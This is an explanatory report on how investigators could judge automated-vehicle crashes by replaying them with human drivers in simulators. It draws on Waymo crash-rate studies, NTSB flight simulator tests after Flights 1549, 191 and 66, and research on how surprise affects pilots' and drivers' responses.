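# Re-running crashes in simulators with human drivers to judge automated vehicles

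## What does it mean to re-run a crash with human drivers?

When a self-driving car hits someone, people usually want to know whether an attentive human driver would have avoided the collision. One way to find out is to re-run the crash. Investigators use recordings and physical evidence to reconstruct where everyone was at each moment and how fast they were moving. They then replay the event with a different driver in one of the vehicles and compare the outcomes. Air accident investigators have done this with pilots, most famously after US Airways Flight 1549 came down in the Hudson River in 2009. The method is much less developed for road crashes, and companies and regulators now mostly use a computer model of a driver for the comparison instead of a person.

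Without a re-run, the judgment of whether a human driver would have avoided a crash can rest on someone's impression. After an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the city's police chief speculated from a video that neither a human nor an automated driver could have avoided the crash, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car’s Fatal Crash Raises More Questions*. Judgments based on models of human drivers can also be disputed. After a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, the company wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that, according to its model, a fully attentive human would have hit the child at a higher speed. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, argued in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026)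 that a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off and never needed a panic stop. Waymo considered what a person could have done once the child came into view, while Koopman considered how a person would have been driving before that.

### Which vehicles the question concerns

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) uses this definition when it orders companies to report crashes. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body SAE International, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, and counts levels 3 to 5 as ADS.

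At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the human must stay fully engaged, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Millions of privately owned cars have this kind of driver assistance. At Level 3, the car drives itself in specified conditions, but somebody must sit in the driver's seat, ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system does all of the driving within a set area or set conditions, and if something fails, it must bring the car to a safe stop without a human taking over, according to a footnote in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4. Level 5, which would work under all conditions, does not yet exist.

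The distinction matters because a Level 2 crash already involves a human driver. Part of the question is why that person did not step in, and a fair replay would have to reproduce the state of mind that supervision brings on. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that watching a machine drive is monotonous, that attention flags, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. A Level 4 crash involves no such person, so replacing the machine with a human is much cleaner. In this report, ADS therefore means a system from which no human has to take over. The Uber vehicle in Tempe falls awkwardly between the two cases because it carried a backup driver.

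### Why crash rates do not answer it

There is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for IIHS, started from 1,692 reports that companies filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. It removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents, and then dropped any that happened off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a car running over small debris.

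The remaining 736 incidents still included many scrapes that an ordinary driver would never report. Human drivers leave around half of all crashes unreported, so a raw count would have made the robotaxis look far worse than they were. The three researchers therefore read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They counted 159 as reportable, including doubtful cases, and 64 of these involved Waymo cars with no human driver. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo because no other company publishes its driverless mileage, which for Waymo was about 50 million miles over the period. For comparison, they used some 900,000 police-reported crash involvements over about 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas and years. They excluded interstates and freeways from both the Waymo and human data.

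| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Waymo rate ÷ human rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Rear-ending another vehicle | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being rear-ended | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
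| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower. The gap varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 3% higher, based on two crashes. The researchers acknowledge that sorting crashes by reading narratives is subjective, and Waymo served only part of each urban area covered by the human figures. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which by itself reduces the number of injuries. These limitations seem unlikely to eliminate a difference that large, but the result applies only to Waymo in the places and years studied.

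The figures are much less helpful to somebody asking about a child who ran into the road. One pedestrian crash is compatible with a rate anywhere from far below the human rate to two-thirds above it. More miles of driving would narrow that range, but two other difficulties would remain.

The human crash rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues point this out. Their benchmark is how humans actually drive, on average, and they treat how well a human could drive as a separate and equally legitimate question. They add that a crash rate lower than that of humans does not make a deployment "safe". Whether an attentive driver would have stopped is a question about how well a human could drive.

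An average can also hide the individual case. de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, simulated a skilled and attentive driver in thousands of cut-ins, in which another car moves into the lane just ahead. The driver collided in about two of every thousand. An ADS that collided in one of every thousand would be the better driver by that measure, even if its one collision came in a gentle cut-in that most people would handle by easing off the accelerator. The two researchers call it an open question whether the authorities and the public would accept this.

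Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, thinks the public will hold companies to the standard of "better than a human driver" crash by crash. De Gelder and Op den Camp note that building a vehicle that prevents every collision a skilled human could prevent might take a long time, and that a less perfect vehicle might have made the roads safer in the meantime. A single crash that nearly anyone would have avoided also does not mean that a fleet is more dangerous than human drivers. Crash rates are the right evidence for deciding whether a fleet does more good than harm, but judging one crash requires examining that crash.

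### The five steps

A replay with human drivers would go as follows.

1. Investigators reconstruct the crash, including the road, the sightlines, and the position and speed of everyone involved from moment to moment.
2. They choose the moment at which the replay starts.
3. They put people who do not know what is coming in the driver's place.
4. They record whether each person collides and, if so, how fast the vehicle is going at impact.
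5. They compare the spread of these results with what the automated vehicle did.

The starting moment determines what the replay measures. A conflict is a situation in which road users will collide unless at least one of them changes course or speed. If the replay begins as the conflict begins, with the vehicle already at the speed the ADS had chosen, it measures only collision avoidance, which is how soon and how hard a person brakes or steers. The delay between the first evidence of the conflict and the evasive action is the driver's response time. If the replay begins a few streets earlier, each person also chooses how fast to approach, so the test also measures conflict avoidance, which is driving in a way that prevents a conflict or makes it easy to resolve.

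Some arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose a pedestrian steps out at a distance *d* ahead of a car travelling at speed *v*. The driver responds after a time *t* and then brakes at a constant deceleration *a*. The car covers a distance *vt* before it begins to slow, and the speed *u* at which it reaches the pedestrian is given by

u² = v² − 2a(d − vt).

If the right-hand side is negative, the car stops in time. (If *vt* is greater than *d*, the car reaches the pedestrian before the driver brakes.) For example, with a distance of 20 metres and firm braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, a driver doing 25 mph who responds in 1 second hits the pedestrian at about 3 mph. One who responds in 1.5 seconds hits at about 20 mph. But a driver who also takes 1.5 seconds and had been doing 20 mph stops nearly a metre short. In this example, driving 5 mph slower helps more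 than responding half a second sooner, and a replay that starts at 25 mph as the pedestrian appears excludes drivers who would already have been going slower.

Koopman criticizes comparisons that begin when the pedestrian becomes visible because they leave out whether the computer should already have been driving more carefully. Starting earlier creates another problem, because people who drive more slowly may reach the spot after the pedestrian has crossed. The investigators must then decide whether to count that as avoiding the crash or as a failure to reproduce it.

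The drivers must not know what is coming, because someone who expects a child to run out will keep a foot over the brake. There must also be a fair number of drivers, because people differ. If 34 of 40 drivers stop in time, a vehicle that hit the pedestrian did worse than most people would have. If 34 hit the pedestrian, most of them at a higher speed than the vehicle did, the vehicle compares well, at least from the moment chosen as the start of the simulation.

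The answer to "Would a human have avoided it?" is therefore a proportion, and somebody has to decide what proportion is enough. De Gelder and Op den Camp use simulated drivers to give each scenario a probability of collision. In their case study, they call a collision reasonably preventable if that probability is below one half. In one scenario, the car ahead brakes at 5 metres per second squared and loses 85% of its speed. By their criterion, the driver behind can reasonably prevent a collision if the car ahead was initially travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), but not if it was travelling at 30 (67 mph). A different threshold would change the speed at which the collision stops being reasonably preventable.

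### Who or what takes the driver's place

The human comparator is the person, group of people or model of a person whose performance in the same situation is compared with the automated vehicle's. There are three ways to supply one.

People can drive through the event in a driving simulator, which has a cab or seat with controls and a computer-generated view of the road. They can crash without getting hurt, and every participant meets the same event. For *Driver Response Time to Cyclist Path Intrusions* (2018), researchers at the University of Guelph in Canada used a complete Pontiac convertible surrounded by a 300-degree screen. They offered their measured response times to crash investigators who have to judge whether a driver could have avoided a cyclist.

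People can also re-enact the event in a real car, on a closed road or test track. The brakes and the forces on the body are then real, but the other party has to be a dummy or a stand-in vehicle, and the layout of the original street is harder to copy. In *Driver Reaction Time in Crash Avoidance Research*, McGehee, Mazzae and Baldwin (2000) had drivers meet a vehicle intruding at an intersection in the Iowa Driving Simulator, and ran a similar scenario on a test track. They found the important reaction times statistically equivalent. This result is encouraging for simulators, but it covers only one kind of conflict, and other comparisons between simulator and track have had mixed results.

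The third option is a computer model of a driver, which is a set of rules for when a person would respond and how hard they would brake or steer. Running the reconstructed crash with the model in place of the original driver is a form of counterfactual simulation, a simulation of what would have happened if one thing had been different. These runs are easy to repeat. de Gelder and Op den Camp ran 10,000 simulations for each of three types of scenario and got nine collisions in one, 24 in another and none in the third. They considered it impracticable to do all of this with real people, and suggested having people drive some of the runs and tuning the models to match them. This is less of a problem when replaying a single crash, which involves one situation instead of thousands.

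Comparing an automated vehicle with a model of a human driver is established practice. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, approved in 2021, forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and it bases the threshold for "preventable" on the simulated performance of a skilled and attentive human driver. Waymo has its own model, NIEON, which represents a non-impaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. Waymo began with the reverse substitution, and *Replaying real life* (2021) describes simulating its ADS in place of human drivers in fatal crashes. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) tested both the ADS and NIEON in reconstructed fatal collisions. In the 16 conflicts that the ADS entered, it reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and the model reduced it by 84%, and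 the ADS did better than the model in every conflict. These are case-by-case comparisons of the kind Koopman asks for, although the human in them is a model that the ADS developer built.

Using human test drivers to judge an ADS in a particular crash is, by contrast, mainly a proposal. Researchers have done parts of it for other reasons. *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* used 53 reports of crashes involving automated vehicles in California between 2015 and 2017 to build ten scenarios, and had people drive these scenarios in a simulator. The study was about how people drive around automated vehicles, so it didn't compare the participants' performance with that of the vehicles in the reports.

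## How do air accident investigators use pilots in simulators?

Air accident investigators have been putting other pilots through reconstructed accidents since at least the 1970s. They program a flight simulator with the aircraft, the weather and the flight path up to the moment the trouble began, and then another pilot takes the controls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates US transport accidents, did this after a Boeing 727 hit the approach lights of a New York airport in 1975, after a DC-10 lost an engine on takeoff from Chicago in 1979, and after US Airways Flight 1549 in 2009.

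Investigators can use these tests to answer different questions. They may want to know whether anyone could have saved the aircraft, or whether it is reasonable to expect that of a crew with only the information and time that the real crew had. They may also be testing the procedures, warnings and certification assumptions on which the crew depended. The answers can differ for the same accident. Pilots in a simulator kept the damaged DC-10 flying, but the NTSB still concluded that nobody could reasonably have expected its crew to do so.

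### The runways that Flight 1549 might have reached

Flight 1549, an Airbus A320 carrying 155 people, took off from New York's LaGuardia airport on January 15, 2009. About 2,750 feet up and four and a half miles from the airport, it flew into a flock of Canada geese and both engines lost nearly all their thrust, according to *Airbus SAS A320-214*, a case history by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Three and a half minutes later the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, ditched in the Hudson River. Everyone survived, although five people were seriously injured.

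One question was whether he could have glided back to a runway. In April 2009 an NTSB group spent three days at Airbus's training center in Toulouse, France. The group included members from Airbus, US Airways, the pilots' union and the French accident investigation bureau. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the group used two A320 simulators, a full-motion one for training pilots and a fixed-base engineering one, whose cockpit does not move.

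The group programmed both simulators with the wind, temperature, weight and balance of the accident flight, and the pilots reproduced its climb as closely as possible until the engines lost thrust. They then followed the US Airways checklist for the failure of both engines and relied on their training and experience. The group had fully briefed them on each maneuver, so they knew what to expect.

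In the engineering simulator, pilots made 20 attempts to reach a runway at LaGuardia or at Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey. Each began shortly before the loss of thrust. The investigators discarded five attempts because of poor data or simulator malfunctions. In eight of the other 15, the pilot turned toward the airport immediately and landed successfully.

| Runway | Attempts | Successful landings |
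|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 22 | 6 | 2 |
| LaGuardia 13 | 7 | 5 |
| Teterboro 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 8 |

With so few attempts, the difference between the two LaGuardia runways could easily be due to chance. The NTSB counted attempts rather than pilots, so the 53% success rate isn't the share of pilots who could have made it back.

An immediate turn leaves out the time every real crew needs to understand what has happened and decide what to do. Sullenberger took the controls about 12 seconds after the bird strike and called for the checklist five seconds after that. A minute after the strike, he told the air traffic controller that he did not think they could reach LaGuardia. To allow for this time, the group made one run in which the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back toward runway 13, and the landing failed.

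One run is weak evidence. The 35 seconds would be called a response time in car studies, and the group tested only that value and an immediate response. Nobody tried 10 or 20 seconds, so the tests don't show how long the crew could have spent deciding and still reached a runway.

The NTSB had other reasons for concluding that ditching "provided the highest probability that the accident would be survivable". A direct return to LaGuardia meant crossing Manhattan. Sullenberger told investigators that turning back would have been an "irrevocable choice", because he would have had nowhere else to land if he could not reach the runway. Nearly half of the simulator attempts failed, even though the pilots knew in advance that the engines would fail. Sullenberger's odds were probably worse, and he had to weigh them against a water landing that he was confident he could make.

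When the NTSB released documents about the tests in May 2010, CBS News' *NTSB: Sully Could Have Made it Back to LaGuardia* left this reasoning out of its headline and led with the successful landings, although the article did explain that they required an immediate decision. Airbus had similarly told the Board that a return to runway 13 was "technically feasible from an aircraft flight performance point of view", but that it thought the Hudson was the most appropriate choice.

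### The river landing that certification assumed

The pilots in Toulouse also tried to land on the river. These runs tested whether pilots could ditch an A320 in the way Airbus had assumed when it certified the aircraft, and had little to do with Sullenberger's decision.

The structural criteria for ditching were based on the aircraft meeting the water on a path only half a degree below the horizontal. Pilots tried 14 times to match this angle, starting 1,500 feet above the river at 200 knots. The NTSB discarded two attempts because of poor data. The remaining 12 were split evenly among three settings of the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give a wing more lift at low speed. In 11 of the 12, the aircraft met the water at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. Flight 1549 had hit the water at 3.4 degrees.

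The exception was an Airbus test pilot, who touched down at 0.2 degrees. The pilot approached fast, used the radar altimeter to level off a few feet above the water, and let the aircraft slow until it settled. Even in normal simulator landings on a LaGuardia runway, the pilots touched down at 0.8 to 1.3 degrees, which is steeper than the ditching target.

The Board concluded that pilots without engine power were unlikely to meet Airbus's ditching conditions in a real emergency, and that nobody had checked during certification whether they could. An FAA test pilot testified that the regulator had checked only whether the aircraft's systems responded as expected to each step of the procedure. The Board therefore recommended that American and European regulators require manufacturers to show that pilots can meet the ditching conditions without engine power and without exceptional skill or strength.

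Briefing the pilots makes this conclusion stronger. They flew in simulated daylight, expected both engines to fail and knew that a mistake would not kill them, yet all but one of the attempts missed the target. A surprised crew at night would be unlikely to do better. The same advantages make the successful attempts to reach a runway harder to interpret, because a crew without them might well have failed.

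The Board found that Sullenberger flew the last 200 feet at 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that keeps a proper margin above a stall, the point at which a wing abruptly loses lift. The low speed made it harder to raise the nose and soften the touchdown, and it contributed to the damage. The Board attributed his difficulty partly to workload and stress. Airbus separately simulated the last 300 feet of the flight and found that the flight control software, which protects against stalling, had limited how far the nose could rise, as its designers intended. In the ditching runs, pilots under much less pressure also came down too steeply, which suggests that the captain's low speed was not the only reason for the hard landing.

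### The DC-10 that pilots could save in the simulator

On May 25, 1979, American Airlines Flight 191 was taking off from Chicago's O'Hare airport when its left engine and the pylon holding it tore away from the wing. The DC-10 stayed in the air for 31 seconds. It climbed to about 325 feet, rolled left until its wings were past vertical, and crashed. All 271 people on board and two on the ground died, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979).

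A DC-10 can normally climb with one of its three engines gone. In this case the engine's separation also severed hydraulic lines in the left wing, and the outer slats on that side, which had been extended for takeoff, retracted. The left wing would now stall at 159 knots, whereas the aircraft would have stalled at 124 knots with its slats extended.

The crew followed the airline's procedure for an engine failure. The first officer held the nose up at 14 degrees, the angle indicated by the flight director, a guidance display. This slowed the aircraft from 172 knots toward its takeoff safety speed of 153 knots. That speed would have been safe for a DC-10 with only an engine missing, but it was below the left wing's new stall speed, and the roll began at 159 knots.

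To find out whether other pilots could have coped, investigators first measured the aerodynamics of a damaged wing in a NASA wind tunnel. They combined the results with flight recorder data and loaded both into a moving-base simulator at Douglas, the manufacturer. After a thorough briefing on the accident flight, thirteen pilots made about 70 takeoffs and two landings. The engine separated on every takeoff, but the investigators varied some of the other failures, including how soon the slats retracted, whether a further hydraulic system failed and whether the stall warning worked.

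Whenever the pilots copied the control inputs and pitch angles from the flight recorder, they lost control and reproduced the accident. Pilots who tried to follow the flight director crashed in the same way. But in many other runs the pilot noticed the roll starting, lowered the nose, gained speed and flew on. Recovery took about 80% of the available right rudder and 70% of the aileron, and the aircraft banked less than 30 degrees. If a pilot then pulled the nose back up to 14 degrees, the roll started again.

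Copying the recorded inputs also tested the simulator. If the simulated aircraft had not crashed, the reconstruction would have been missing something, and investigators could have learned very little from the recoveries. The same test makes sense for a road crash. Before anyone else drives, investigators can feed the vehicle's recorded steering and braking into the simulation and see whether the collision happens.

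The recoveries showed that the aircraft was controllable above 159 knots and that a pilot who recognized the roll as a stall could get out of it. The Board nevertheless did not fault the crew, for reasons given in the NTSB's *Report on the 1979 Chicago Crash* (1979), a reprint of the accident analysis.

The pilots who recovered all knew about the accident. The stall warning was also working on the successful simulator flights, and it allowed for the retracted slats. On Flight 191 the stickshaker, a motor that shakes the control column before a stall, had no electrical power. The crew could not see the wing or the engine from the cockpit, and the slat indicator had failed. Because only the outer part of one wing stalled, the aircraft would have produced little or none of the shaking that usually precedes a stall, and turbulence could have hidden any that occurred. The crew also knew they were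 flying faster than the takeoff safety speed, which is normally well above the stall speed, so they had little reason to suspect a stall.

All of the participating pilots agreed that it was not reasonable to expect the crew to recognize the stall or recover from the roll, and the Board concurred. No run had tested this. Unlike the crew, the successful pilots knew about the accident and had a working stall warning, and investigators did not put an uninformed pilot in a simulator with the warning switched off. By then it would have been difficult to find a DC-10 pilot who had not heard of the accident. The conclusion depends on the analysis of what the crew could see and feel, and on the opinions of pilots who had just flown the same takeoff in the simulator.

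The FAA ran a second series of about 84 takeoffs and 28 landings with the slats retracted on one side and all warnings working. According to the NTSB, none of the pilots had trouble controlling the aircraft. A crew's inability to find out that the slats were retracted was therefore a bigger problem than the retraction itself. Because of the simulator tests, the FAA required better stall warning before the DC-10 could fly again. Operators had to have either two working stall warning computers or one modified to receive information about the slats on both wings.

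Pilots in the tests also crashed when they followed the engine-failure procedure, but could climb away if they ignored the flight director and kept their speed up. The Board listed "the intolerance of prescribed operational procedures to this unique emergency" among the contributing causes. It attributed the accident mainly to damage from improper maintenance. Mechanics had been removing the engine and pylon as a single unit with a forklift, which had cracked the structure that held the pylon to the wing.

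### The storm over Kennedy airport

Simulator tests after an earlier accident gave no clear answer. On June 24, 1975, Eastern Air Lines Flight 66, a Boeing 727, was approaching New York's Kennedy airport through a thunderstorm when it sank below its proper path and struck the approach light towers. The crash killed 113 of the 124 people on board, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1976).

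Investigators first had to reconstruct the wind. They worked out from the flight recorder how the aircraft had moved, compared this with how a 727 should have moved at the same weight and thrust, and attributed the difference to the wind. This gave them the wind's total effect but not its direction. Another Eastern aircraft had abandoned its approach to the same runway less than eight minutes earlier, and its newer recorder had stored extra measurements. The investigators used these to separate the vertical and horizontal winds, then fit the result to Flight 66. They concluded that at about 400 feet, Flight 66 had been in a downdraft of 21 feet per second when its headwind dropped by 15 knots in four seconds.

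The calculations suggested that for brief periods the wind might have exceeded what the aircraft could counter even at full thrust. The investigators could not calculate how much height the aircraft would have lost, because that also depended on its speed when it entered the wind and on how fast the pilot reacted. They decided that the only valid way to find out was to use pilots in a simulator.

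The investigators used a Boeing simulator with a black-and-white view of the runway, and programmed it with several models of the wind. A new pilot would inevitably stray from Flight 66's path, so each model also needed winds for the air above and below that path. No recorder had flown through that air, so the investigators had to assume what its winds were. Replays of road crashes face a similar problem, because a driver who brakes earlier than the original driver may cause other people to behave in ways that no camera recorded.

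Fourteen pilots flew a total of 54 approaches. Nine of them were or had been qualified to fly the 727. The investigators asked the pilots to hold 140 to 145 knots, which was 10 to 15 knots above the usual approach speed and similar to the margin the Eastern crew had added. The pilots could land or break off the approach, but were to avoid coming down short of the runway.

On 18 of these, the simulated aircraft sank low enough to hit the approach lights. On 31 the pilot broke off the approach, and on five the aircraft reached the runway in a position where the pilot could try to land. The approaches that hit the lights had usually entered the worst of the wind at about 145 knots, while the average for most approaches was about 150, so a difference of even a few knots may have affected the outcome.

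The pilots who hit the lights also did not want to interrupt their scan of the instruments to check the engine settings, and most of them added less thrust than they thought they had. Stopping the descent meant raising the nose by about nine degrees, and several pilots had to pull harder on the controls than they had expected.

Pilots in the simulator avoided the lights on two-thirds of the approaches, but the Board called the tests inconclusive on whether the accident crew could have avoided the crash by relying on its instruments and responding quickly. The simulator pilots were ready for the drop, and most reacted at once. The investigators told them to try switching from their instruments to the view outside, as a crew does before landing, but wrote that any attempt to simulate surprise was "futile". Pilots also hesitated to look outside, partly because the simulator had no peripheral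 view.

That was a serious gap, because the Board believed Flight 66's pilots had been looking for the runway through heavy rain as their aircraft began to sink. Seven of the ten simulator pilots who commented thought they would have noticed the wind's effects later if they had been looking outside. Eight of the ten thought they might have crashed in a real aircraft. These are opinions, and people may be too modest or too generous when they imagine themselves in a colleague's place, but they are a good reason not to treat the 36 approaches that didn't hit the lights as a measure of what unprepared crews would have done.

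The tests were more informative about how to help pilots in future. The Board included the nine-degree correction and the pilots' weak responses among its findings. It asked the FAA to develop typical models of thunderstorm winds for training simulators, and it also asked for equipment to detect such winds near runways.

### A dispute over the timeline of Air India 171

Simulator tests can also cast doubt on a reconstruction. Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787, crashed seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad on June 12, 2025, killing 260 people. Part of the dispute about the crash concerns the ram air turbine, a small windmill that drops down from the aircraft to supply emergency power.

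Prokerala's *Pilot body urges fresh Boeing 787 simulator tests* (2026) reports that India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau said the turbine began supplying hydraulic power four to five seconds after the engines' fuel supply was interrupted. In June 2026, the Federation of Indian Pilots asked the bureau for new 787 simulator tests. It cited a submission from an American law firm representing passengers and families, which said the delay was about 18 seconds in a simulator. If the delay was that long, the federation suggested, something other than the loss of fuel might have deployed the turbine, according to The New Indian Express' *Pilot's body FIP asks AAIB to carry out simulator tests* (2026). The federation has also done simulator tests, and Chitra, in *FPJ Exclusive*, reported that the results suggested the fuel switches had stayed on for the first seconds of the flight and that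 the pilots may not have caused the engines to shut down.

The turbine tests measure a machine's delay rather than a pilot's skill. They matter only if the simulator reproduces that delay accurately, as the federation's letter acknowledged. A simulator can be very good for practicing landings and still have the wrong timing for a backup system that pilots almost never use. When the simulator and the recorded timeline disagree, either could be wrong, and more runs in the same simulator would not show which. Measurements from a real 787 would be more useful. The organizations behind the tests also have an interest in the outcome, which is a reason for the official investigators to repeat the tests.

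In late July 2026, the Indian government told Parliament that investigators had found no abnormality in the fuel control switch's locking mechanism and that the final report was nearly ready, according to IANS' *Air India Crash* (2026). As of August 3, the authorities had not published a comprehensive report, according to aero.de's *Indien* (2026).

### What was possible and what it was reasonable to expect

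One successful run in a faithful simulator is enough to show that an escape was possible, so it makes sense to use the best pilots available and tell them everything. Whether the crew could reasonably have been expected to escape depends, as with drivers, on the proportion of competent but unsuspecting pilots who would succeed with only the crew's information, warnings and time.

The NTSB did not measure that proportion for Flight 1549, Flight 191 or Flight 66. It used judgment to decide whether what was possible was also reasonable to expect. For Flight 1549, it added a delay to one run. For Flight 191, it considered which warnings the crew had lost and asked the simulator pilots whether they would have expected anyone to recover. For Flight 66, the simulator pilots thought they might have crashed too, and the NTSB left the question open.

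Aviation is therefore only a partial precedent for judging automated vehicles. Its investigators have shown how to reconstruct an event, check the simulator against the recording and have other pilots fly it. But these investigations did not establish what proportion of pilots would have done better, and a claim that an ADS did worse than most attentive drivers would have done requires that proportion for drivers. It should be easier to obtain for cars. Few people can fly a DC-10, and most of them will have heard about a crash that killed 273 people, whereas millions of drivers have never heard of a particular collision at a junction.

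Tests with drivers who know what is coming could still save road investigators some work. If nearly all of these drivers hit the pedestrian when starting from the same place and speed as the ADS, unwarned drivers would hardly do better, so the investigators could conclude that the collision was unavoidable from that point on. If most of the warned drivers stop in time, the investigators learn only that stopping was possible, and they would then need to test drivers who do not expect the pedestrian.

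The DC-10 tests also suggest varying more than who is at the controls. Investigators compared runs with different warnings and different ways of flying, which showed them that the problem was the procedure and the missing information. For an ADS, they could also vary the approach speed, to separate the effect of late braking from that of driving too fast beforehand.

Investigators ran the aviation tests to find causes that somebody could remove. US law bars the use of NTSB accident reports in civil suits for damages arising from the accident. After Flight 66, the NTSB saw "no useful purpose" in dwelling critically on individual actions or judgments within the air traffic system. In its statement of probable cause, it did cite the pilots' delay in recognizing and correcting the descent, but it added that the winds might have been too severe even for a crew that did everything right. Investigators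 trying to prevent the next accident can recommend better training and wind detectors without settling whether such a crew could have coped. Anyone judging whether an automated vehicle drove worse than a competent human has to establish what that human could have done, which will take better evidence than a single run with a 35-second delay.

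## How much does it matter whether the drivers know what is coming?

It can matter enough to reverse the verdict on the automated vehicle. Someone who expects an emergency notices it sooner, has a response ready and doesn't have to work out what is happening. The pilots who tried to return Flight 1549 to a runway in the simulator had all these advantages.

Suppose two drivers are travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) when a pedestrian steps out. The driver who expects the pedestrian responds in 1 second, the one who doesn't responds in 1.5 seconds, and both then brake at 7 metres per second squared. The first needs about 26 metres to stop and the second about 33, because the car travels another 6.7 metres in the extra half second. If the pedestrian is less than 26 metres ahead, both drivers hit them, and at more than 33 metres neither does. Between those distances, only the driver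 who expects the pedestrian stops in time. At about 26 metres, that driver just avoids the pedestrian, while the other hits them at about 22 mph.

A simulator isn't needed to judge a crash with a pedestrian who stepped out 5 metres or 100 metres ahead of the vehicle. The disputed cases will tend to fall between or near those distances. Testing them with drivers who know what is coming would hold the automated vehicle to a standard that few people meet in traffic.

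### Pilots who know the procedure

Airline pilots practice emergencies regularly, so they are a good group for testing whether surprise still matters to people who know what to do. Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots on a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on takeoff. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched those in training. They often struggled or made critical errors when the researchers presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release about the study.

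The unfamiliar versions may have been both harder to recognize and less expected, so the study doesn't isolate surprise. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* that the study also didn't report checking how surprised the pilots were. Their own experiment used one emergency and changed what the pilots expected.

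Twenty airline pilots first practiced recovering from eight upsets, four of them stalls, so the procedure was fresh in their minds. Each pilot then faced a new stall twice, once with warning and once without, in an order that varied between pilots. In both runs, a strong tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator trimmed the nose up without alerting the pilot. Before the unannounced stall, the experimenters let the pilot believe that the stall exercises were over and that a study of disorientation illusions had begun. As that stall started, they also asked for a sickness rating on a scale beside the throttle levers, which drew the pilot's eyes away from the instruments.

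| Step in the recovery | Pilots who met the criterion when expecting the stall | Pilots who met it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Disengage the autothrottle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose before anything else | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Keep the nose down enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the pitch trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Fourteen pilots met fewer criteria when surprised, and none met more. The average time to the first control input rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, although the researchers warn that the distraction probably contributed. They explain the rest by pilots having to replace one understanding of the situation with another. One pilot said he had a different "mental image" of the task and "had to switch".

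All 20 pilots still recovered safely both times, because the scenario left room for mistakes. An investigator who recorded only whether the aircraft recovered would have seen no effect of surprise.

With less room, surprise can decide the outcome. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Kinney and O'Hare in which 22 pilots faced an engine failure. None crashed when they expected the failure, but 45.5% crashed or attempted a water landing when it came without warning. That percentage is imprecise because there were so few pilots, but if the test had used only the warned flights, it would have seemed that competent pilots do not crash after an engine failure.

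### Drivers who meet the same emergency twice

*A farewell to brake reaction times?* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016) recounts the main conclusion of Green's commonly cited 2000 review of braking studies, which was that expectation affects drivers' response time more than anything else. Green estimated 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for a driver who fully expects to brake, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common signal such as brake lights, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise such as something suddenly entering the driver's path. At 30 mph, a car travels about 10 metres further in the slowest of these times than in the fastest.

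Summala objected in the same year that such estimates paid too little attention to urgency. When a situation is urgent enough, drivers may brake within a second even if they had no reason to expect it. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations*, which covers four coordinated braking studies, also reports a faster response than Green's figure for surprises, averaging about 1.1 seconds for an unexpected object. Green and Summala agree that response times vary with the circumstances, so investigators are better off measuring how quickly people respond in a reconstruction of the particular crash than taking a number from a table.

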